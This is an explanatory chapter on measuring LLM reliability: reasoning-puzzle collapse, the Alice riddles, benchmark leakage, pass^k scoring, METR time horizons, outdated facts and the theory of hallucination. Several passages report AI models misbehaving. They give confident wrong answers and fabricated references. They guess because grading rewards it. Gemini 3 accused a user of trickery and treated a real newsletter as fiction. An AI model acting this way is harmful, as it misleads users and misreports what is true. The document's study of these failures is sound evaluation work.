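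Another suggestion is that the models understood the puzzle but sometimes produced a wrong token because tokens were drawn at random, and that longer lists gave them more chances to make such an error. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It failed every eight-disk puzzle. With random draws, it had solved 18 percent of them and failed completely only at nine disks. Random draws were therefore not the main cause. The test does not rule out a small error rate per move, however, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

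### The puzzle that had no solution

Lawsen's most damaging point was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved, and scored every attempt at them as a failure. The study's boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and mathematicians had already published the result that a boat that size cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. Lawsen writes that models lost points for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model doing so.

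Shojaee and colleagues now use only the cases with fewer than six pairs. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds, because most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, and three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two.

In one of the published traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to get two actors and their two agents across a river. It first rejected several legal moves because it thought they broke the rules. It then settled on a plan in which the second actor and the second agent cross to join the first actor, while the first agent stays behind. This breaks the rule, because the first actor is now with someone else's agent and without their own. The model correctly listed who was on each bank after that move, but still concluded that the rule was never broken and presented the plan as correct.

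The instructions included a full, correct solution to the two-pair puzzle as an example of the answer format, so the model could have copied it. The error is clearly an invalid step, because the model stated the rule and recorded the positions correctly but drew a conclusion that does not follow from them. That step also caused a hallucination, the model's closing claim that the plan met every requirement.

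The models did worse on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 boat trips than on a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models saw little of it in training. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because someone who knows the Hanoi procedure never has to choose between moves, while other puzzles require a search through alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move River Crossing has far fewer possible move sequences than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. That comparison only matters if the solver has to search for the Hanoi solution, and the models didn't have to, since they could state the procedure. The explanations based on training data and on search are compatible, but neither side measured how often each puzzle appears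 in training data.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so a model that followed the instructions may have done extra work that earned no credit.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues also added the recursive Hanoi procedure to the prompt in pseudocode, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected a clear improvement, because finding a method should take more work than applying one.

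Goedecke did not find this surprising. The Hanoi procedure appears many times in any large collection of web text, so including it in the prompt gave the models no new information. To answer this criticism, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode they supplied is a brute-force search that tries moves and backs up from dead ends. This test is less convincing than the first because a model that followed the pseudocode faithfully would have to do far more work than the solution requires.

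Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, so the models had to state the procedure but not carry it out. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is plausible because such programs are common on the web. A model could therefore have recalled the program, so the result is weak evidence of reasoning.

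Together, the two results show that the models could produce a correct general method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out themselves for more than a hundred or so moves without a mistake. This difference often disappears in ordinary use because many products let the model run the program it has written. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) similarly describes the collapse as an "agentic gap". Shojaee and colleagues answer that a model that cannot carry out logical steps by itself may not use tools reliably either. Their concern applies most when the model has to do the steps itself because no ready-made program exists, as in checking whether a set of contract terms is consistent.

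### What changed in the conference version

The study appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later in 2025. For that version, Shojaee and colleagues kept the three regimes and the fall in effort but worded some claims more cautiously. They now say that accuracy falls to "near-zero" rather than to zero, and that the models stay "mostly" well below their length limits. They also changed the end of the summary, which had raised questions about the models' "true reasoning capabilities" in the preprint, to raise questions about the nature of those capabilities.

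The researchers also now exclude responses that don't follow the requested format. This should remove outright refusals from the count, but it would not remove responses like the one Chan saw, where the model wrote a wrong list in the correct format without working it out. They added another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, so the comparison no longer depends on only two companies' models.

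### How sceptics read the collapse

Marcus thinks the study confirms an argument that dates back to 1998: neural networks handle cases that resemble their training examples but tend to break down outside that range. Marcus admits that many people also fail on the eight-disk tower, but replies that people invented computers for exactly this sort of task. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument depends on what the models' traces contain, not on models having limits that people lack. In Mirzadeh's view, the traces show that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent".

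Subbarao Kambhampati draws a milder conclusion in a message that Marcus quotes. Kambhampati writes that language models don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm, but that this is "not a complete deal killer" for using them. He thinks of reasoning models as learning to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. The Hanoi results fit this description well. An approximation can stay correct for a hundred moves and then go wrong, and better training can delay the failure without eliminating it.

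Chan objects to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. Few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, and Chan would write a script instead, as the models did. Chan finds it more useful to ask how well a model's learned rules of thumb carry over to the tasks people care about. A limit on how many steps a model can write out is real, but it is much narrower than an inability to reason.

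The mathematical results of 2026 help settle part of this dispute, because they include a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, which is not a familiar problem. Marcus's 2025 claim in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, that models do very well on familiar problems with no wrinkles but "On anything else they are suspect," therefore no longer holds as a general rule. His narrower warning still stands that a model may solve every puzzle in an easy test set, such as the tower with four disks, and leave users wrongly believing it has a general solution. Anyone who tests a model on small cases should also try cases as large as the real ones.

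Today's models may not collapse at the same sizes, since all the models in the Apple study were more than a year and a half old by December 2026. Readers of Marcus's article were already reporting successes with eight and nine disks on other models, though these were single attempts, and at least one of the models also wrote code. A collapse only at larger sizes would fit both Kambhampati's view and Chan's. Distinguishing between the two views would require testing whether the new models still break down at some larger size that leaves plenty of room for the answer.

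### The same question with different numbers

When a model fails a large puzzle, it can be unclear whether the cause is faulty logic or the length of the task. Altered questions avoid this problem because every version is equally short.

Several of the Apple researchers had used this method in 2024 in a benchmark named GSM-Symbolic. They turned primary-school word problems from an existing test into templates to generate many versions of each problem. Brodsky reports in *AI's mathematical mirage*, an article for IBM, that most of the models did significantly worse on the new versions. However, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* that some models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, handled them well. GSM-Symbolic is therefore more useful as history than as evidence about current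 models. A related test by the same group, GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant details to the problems. Chan, who is otherwise critical of such work, considers it a fair demonstration that framing can greatly change a model's behaviour, but adds that models seem to be getting harder to distract.

Nezhurina and colleagues built a test around a single question: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, but a solver who forgets to count Alice will answer two. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

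The best models of 2024 did poorly. On average, GPT-4o was right 59 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent, and most of the others stayed below 40 percent. But GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. With 30 attempts per version, chance would typically move a score by about nine percentage points at most, so it can't explain a difference that large. Telling the model to think carefully did not remove these swings.

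To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers then kept the description of Alice's family but asked easier questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original question did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The answer to the last question is M + 1, the same as the answer to the original, so the models could count Alice among the girls and add correctly, but failed to do so when the question was about her brother.

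These control questions work much like probe questions, except that they test operations instead of facts. They show that a model can perform every operation a problem requires and still fail to combine them, and that its success may depend on irrelevant details such as which numbers appear. It is therefore risky to rely on a model for similar questions after it answers one correctly.

The wrong answers often came with persuasive explanations and a confident tone. They are hallucinations by the definition used here, even though the models were not missing any facts, so looking up more would not have helped. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped either, because the most common answer was wrong on the versions with low scores. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that weaker models sometimes reached the right number through several mistakes that cancelled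 out. They read these responses by hand and did not count them as correct.

### Practice on the test question

A published question can end up in the training data of later models. Nezhurina and colleagues released the Alice question in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model answered all four versions almost perfectly, as well as a version with Bob in place of Alice. But its accuracy dropped sharply on an unpublished version with nearly the same structure that included both Alice and Bob.

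The researchers suspect that the published question had leaked into the model's training. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, they further trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the original question. It then did very well on the original and the Bob version but still failed on the version with both names. So leakage can produce the pattern, but this does not prove that it happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only about a month separated the two releases, so the question would have had to enter the training data very late. Older riddles of the same type might have had a similar effect.

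In the experiment, training the model on one form of a question improved its score on that form but taught it little about a closely related one. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a company's own version of the same task.

### Whether reasoning models do better

Nezhurina and colleagues wrote further variants to test reasoning models on questions they were less likely to have seen. One, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and adds a sentence to remove any ambiguity. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on this question with scores on the 2024 AIME contest.

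| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 59 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70 | 54 |
| o1-mini | 64 | 53 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73 | 0.3 |

A model's score on a difficult contest is a poor guide to how it will do on an easy question. The first and last models in the table are the same size, but the one with the better contest score almost never got the friends question right. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still varied a great deal from one set of numbers to another.

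Reasoning traces did help, though. Most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30 and 60 percent correct across this question and two harder ones, whereas the largest models without traces, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed well below 20 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 percent, and their scores changed little between versions of the questions. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong swings, but the paper's results show only weak ones for that model. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out that these two models were trained on leaked test questions, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

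If leakage is not the explanation, the best reasoning models had largely overcome this weakness by early 2025. The study includes no models newer than 2025, so its scores can't be taken to describe models in late 2026. The researchers also acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse. A weakness with one type of family riddle is weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are elsewhere.

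The method will stay useful for longer than the scores, and it needs no special equipment. Nezhurina and colleagues have published their code and the models' raw answers, so anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. Since the original questions are now public, a tester should write new ones that resemble the work the model will be used for, change details that don't affect the answer, and ask the model each version many times.

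## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

Models in the Alice tests could answer one version of a question correctly almost every time and another version almost never, a difference that an average score hides. A model that scores 90 percent might always fail the same tenth of the questions, in which case a tester can find those questions and avoid using the model for them. If the model instead fails every question one time in ten, any answer could be wrong.

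To tell these cases apart, a tester can vary and repeat questions as in the Alice tests, starting a new conversation for each attempt and keeping the settings the same. The tester then records how often at least one attempt is correct and how often all of them are.

According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only an average score for their evaluations, and too often base it on a single run.

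### Scoring any success and every success

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. Both equal ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

To estimate them for one question, a tester makes n attempts and counts the correct ones, c. The formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

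pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and it is 0 if k is larger than n. Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and five of them leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. Every choice of four includes at least one correct attempt, so pass@4 is 1. The table shows how the scores change with the number of correct attempts.

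| Correct out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

These estimates come from recorded attempts, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that choosing among recorded attempts is not the same as making new ones. If five of six recorded attempts are correct, four chosen at random will all be correct with probability 0.33. A model whose true success rate is five in six would get four new attempts right with probability (5/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.48. The formulas are correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but six attempts at one question give only a rough figure. Even six correct answers out of six are weak evidence, because a model that is right 61 percent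 of the time will get all six right about one time in twenty. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, adds that pass^k predicts new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same.

Pass@k suits tasks such as finding a proof, where Lean can pick out the one valid attempt, and pass^k suits tasks such as payroll, where every answer has to be right. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World*, three models each tried 25 tasks eight times. The Grok model solved 20 tasks at least once but only one all eight times, while the Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times.

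*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a larger test of 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^20, at 48 percent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average accuracy, with 58 percent, but second on pass^20, with 47 percent. If it had a 58 percent chance of solving each task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for only about one in 50,000 tasks. So most of its successes must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time, while it failed most attempts at the rest.

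### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to questions that people find easy. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, six times each. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In others, it has to sort a list, edit a string of letters or follow an object through a series of moves. The models had no search or other tools.

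The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 scores of the four prompts. It estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt four times.

The table gives the results for the five best models and two others, in percent.

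| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, one prompt | pass^4, whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and each could solve at least one prompt in every family. But they averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 answers had to be right.

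That is still much better than we would expect if errors were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.61). The models did better because they tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly, so their errors affected fewer families.

The errors cluster mostly on single prompts rather than whole families. If errors were random, the five best models would have a pass^4 of about 89 percent on a single prompt, but they averaged 95.5 percent. If failures on a family's four prompts were independent, that average would give a family score of about 83 percent, close to the actual 85.8 percent. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts.

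Models from different companies also often failed the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together had 11 in 324. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the variant was clear and followed the same logic as the others.

A tester with a limited budget therefore has reason to ask four versions of a question four times each rather than one version 16 times, since repeating one version can't reveal that a slightly different one would fail. Repeating a prompt is also a poor safeguard against errors by the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 was only 0.1 points above its pass@1, so when it got a prompt wrong, it usually got it wrong every time.

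### What went wrong on the easy questions

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73 percent of them to visual perception, most often to misjudging a position or direction in a picture or miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the tested models, but Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the same failures and attributed 72 percent to visual perception. Since 58 percent of the prompts include a picture, some of this share reflects the choice of questions. Still, the nine best models had family scores of 83 to 97 percent on text-only prompts, compared with 64 to 89 percent on prompts with pictures.

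A model that miscounts the mugs may still reason soundly from the wrong count, so most failures on this exam are weak evidence about reasoning. Extra reasoning also did little to prevent them. When researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks.

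Some of the other errors are reasoning errors. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version in the prompt, or accepted a false premise. Smaller models sometimes derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

The scores don't measure the error rate on everyday questions, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. They also counted refusals as failures, although a refusal interrupts the work without misleading anyone. Excluding refusals and other missing answers would raise Claude Opus 5.5's family score from 63 to 67 percent.

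The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models, because the researchers didn't ask people to answer all four versions of a question four times. Four people tried each seed question without tools, and the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of them solved. Even on those, individuals were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models on a single try.

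### How errors add up over a long task

A long task resembles a series of questions that all need correct answers. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the result, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p<sup>t</sup>. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model can finish with success rate s:

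H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The last assumption matters most. If a model with a 1 percent error rate corrects nine in ten of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent. Very long computer-checked proofs are possible partly because the model can try again when Lean rejects a step.

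*LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. If 99 steps never fail and one succeeds 37 percent of the time, the task succeeds about as often as one with 100 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, but a check on the one hard step would fix the first task.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning trace, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

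The researchers then edited the conversation history to vary the number of wrong totals. They scored each new addition separately, so carrying an old mistake forward did not count as a new one. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for larger models. But reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single reply. Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps, while R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These are 2025 models, and the task, adding numbers from a list, is much simpler than most work.

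Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, are failures of execution, not reasoning. By the definition used here, a wrong addition is still an invalid step. But their distinction helps in choosing a fix, because when a model already has the plan, a calculator or a check helps more than a better plan.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success

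METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on realistic long tasks, mostly in software. Skilled people attempt each task to establish how long it takes them, and an AI agent usually attempts it six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, and the agent may finish much faster than a person would.

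*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, that put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes. If the risk of error per minute of work were constant, the 50 percent horizon would be about three times the 80 percent one. It was more than five times as long, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty.

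In METR's data on individual tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon therefore does not mean that the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at every task of that length. Someone with a recurring task can run it several times to find out which group it belongs to.

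Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at 50 percent success. On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

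The trend in time horizons is more certain than the figure for any one model. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older test had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

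The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

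Horizons may be far shorter in ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and no program can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Requests that nobody could fulfil could explain part of the gap, since an 80 percent horizon shrinks sharply if even a fifth of short tasks are impossible.

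Other tests on real work found weaknesses too. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

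Even an 80 percent success rate is too low for running a payroll, but METR does not publish a 99 percent time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company that runs its own test would also need to see a model complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

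## Checking whether a fact was missing or out of date

A company can use a failure rate to see how often a model goes wrong, but not why. The easiest cause to check is a missing or outdated fact, because the check requires little more than a date and a second attempt at the question.

### How a fact can be absent

Some facts are missing because they are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, so the model was already about ten months out of date at release. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap between cutoff and release was two or three months.

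Facts that change after training cause a different problem, because the model has an answer that used to be right. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces and centrally run cities into 34. For a model with an earlier cutoff, the number 63 appears many times in the training data, and nothing there marks it as doubtful. The model is correct if it says that Vietnam had 63 provinces as of January 2025, but giving the same number without a date is a hallucination.

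Other facts are old but too rare in the training text for the model to have learned. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and they named three different universities. Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001, long before any chatbot's training cutoff, so an early date doesn't prove that a model has learned a fact. Training text also contains errors, which a model may learn instead of the fact.

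### Dating the fact and supplying it

Suppose someone asks a model for the average population of a Vietnamese province. The country has about 101 million people. A model that divides by 63 will answer 1.6 million, but the current figure is about 3 million. The check goes as follows:

1. List the facts that the answer depends on and compare each with a current source. Here the population is right and the number of provinces is wrong.

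2. Find out when the correct fact became true. The merger took effect in July 2025.

3. Compare that date with the cutoff the developer gives for the model. A model with a cutoff in January 2025 could not have learned about the completed merger. If the fact is only a few months older than the cutoff, the model may still lack it, because people keep writing about an event for years and the training data contain only the earliest of those texts.

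4. Start a new conversation, state the current fact, and ask the original question again. Leave out any hint about the method, or the hint might be what corrects the answer.

5. Ask the question several times with the fact and several times without it. One correct answer could be luck. If the model is wrong ten times out of ten without the fact and right ten times out of ten with it, the fact made the difference.

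A corrected answer shows that the model was not using the right information, but the model may have stored it, because a reminder can bring out a stored fact that the question alone did not. If the fact dates from after the training cutoff, a model without search cannot have stored it. An older fact may be either missing or stored but not recalled, so the tester still has to check for a recall failure.

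If the answer is still wrong, a missing fact is not the whole explanation. The model may have made a mistake with the fact it was given, or it may not have used that fact. Asking it to state the number of provinces it used will usually show which.

### Sound steps from an old premise

In a well-known case from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release, told the model that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* both report that the model rejected this. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pre-training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date and apologised once it could look up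 current information.

The accusation follows logically from the false premise that the year is 2024. If that were true, nobody could have a genuine news report from November 2025, so any such report would have to be fake. Someone who checked only the logic would find no mistake, and better logic would only have made the model more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The premise, however, came partly from bad reasoning. The model didn't know the current date and treated the end of its training data as the present. Data that end in 2024 show only that the present is no earlier than 2024, and since companies usually release models months after the data end, a later date was much more likely.

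The same premise can affect work even when nobody asks about the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who used Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning trace shows that it decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" because of the 2025 date. An edit made on that basis could look fine even though the model had no reason to keep the text accurate.

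These anecdotes are about one model, so they don't show how often models reject new information. But they give testers a reason to confirm that a model has accepted a supplied fact before attributing an error to its reasoning.

### Why training produces wrong facts

A missing fact would do little harm if models output "I don't know" in response. Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations for why models often give an answer instead, one concerning pre-training and the other what happens afterwards.

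The first explanation compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. To use a language model as a judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>IIV</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

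Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, err<sub>IIV</sub> is its error rate when judging whether a statement is valid ("Is It Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it will misjudge about half of them. Twice err<sub>IIV</sub> is then about 1, so nearly every birthday the model produces will be wrong.

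The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pre-training pushes δ towards 0, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many of them the model saw exactly once. This uses an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, if 20 percent of the birthday examples in the training data concern people who appear only once, about 20 percent of future birthday questions will concern people the model has never seen. The full bound, which holds with at least 99 percent probability,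 is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once. If sr is 20 percent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18 percent with 100 million examples and about 8 percent with one million. The rule that the error rate is at least 20 percent when 20 percent of facts appear once is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

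The theorem's bound applies to base models, and post-training can change their behaviour. It does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

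### How far the bound applies

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a similar bound for a model that receives no prompts and can't say "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about probabilities, the 2023 bound gives no information once the number of training statements exceeds |U|/K − 1, where U is the set of plausible statements missing from the training data and K measures how sparse true facts are. The extra assumption matters a great deal because real training sets are enormous.

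The 2025 theorem makes its own strong assumption, that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of the others. This fits birthdays well but dissertation titles less well, because a person's field makes some titles much more likely than others. A model can use such clues to guess better than the theorem allows, so the theorem explains why models make errors on rare facts but does not predict the error rate for a particular subject.

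### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The second explanation is that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit.

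They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 75 percent, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2. A guess at 60 percent confidence then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, which scores 0. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected value of +0.6.

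| Confidence | Ordinary grading | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

Under ordinary grading, the expected score of a guess is never below zero, so tuning a model for high scores encourages guessing at any level of confidence. Search does not remove this incentive, because a guess can still raise the score when the search finds nothing useful.

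The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that today's models learned to guess because of benchmark scores. In a talk, Vempala, a co-author, described the work of Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". The paper reprints a result from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That fits the explanation, but other features of the training could have had the same effect. An experiment that trained two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for errors and one without, would be better evidence.

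Under the proposal, a model can follow a 75 percent threshold only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The proposal also treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong middle name, and it ignores the many ways of expressing doubt short of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits.

Users can create the same incentive with their own instructions. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Many important papers in these fields appeared at conferences, so the models often had too few real journal articles to offer. The prompt required them to fill in every field and allowed no explanation. They could report low confidence in an item but could not leave it out. With reasoning switched on,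 11 to 12 percent of the references were entirely made up. Someone checking whether a model lacks a fact should allow "I don't know" as an answer.

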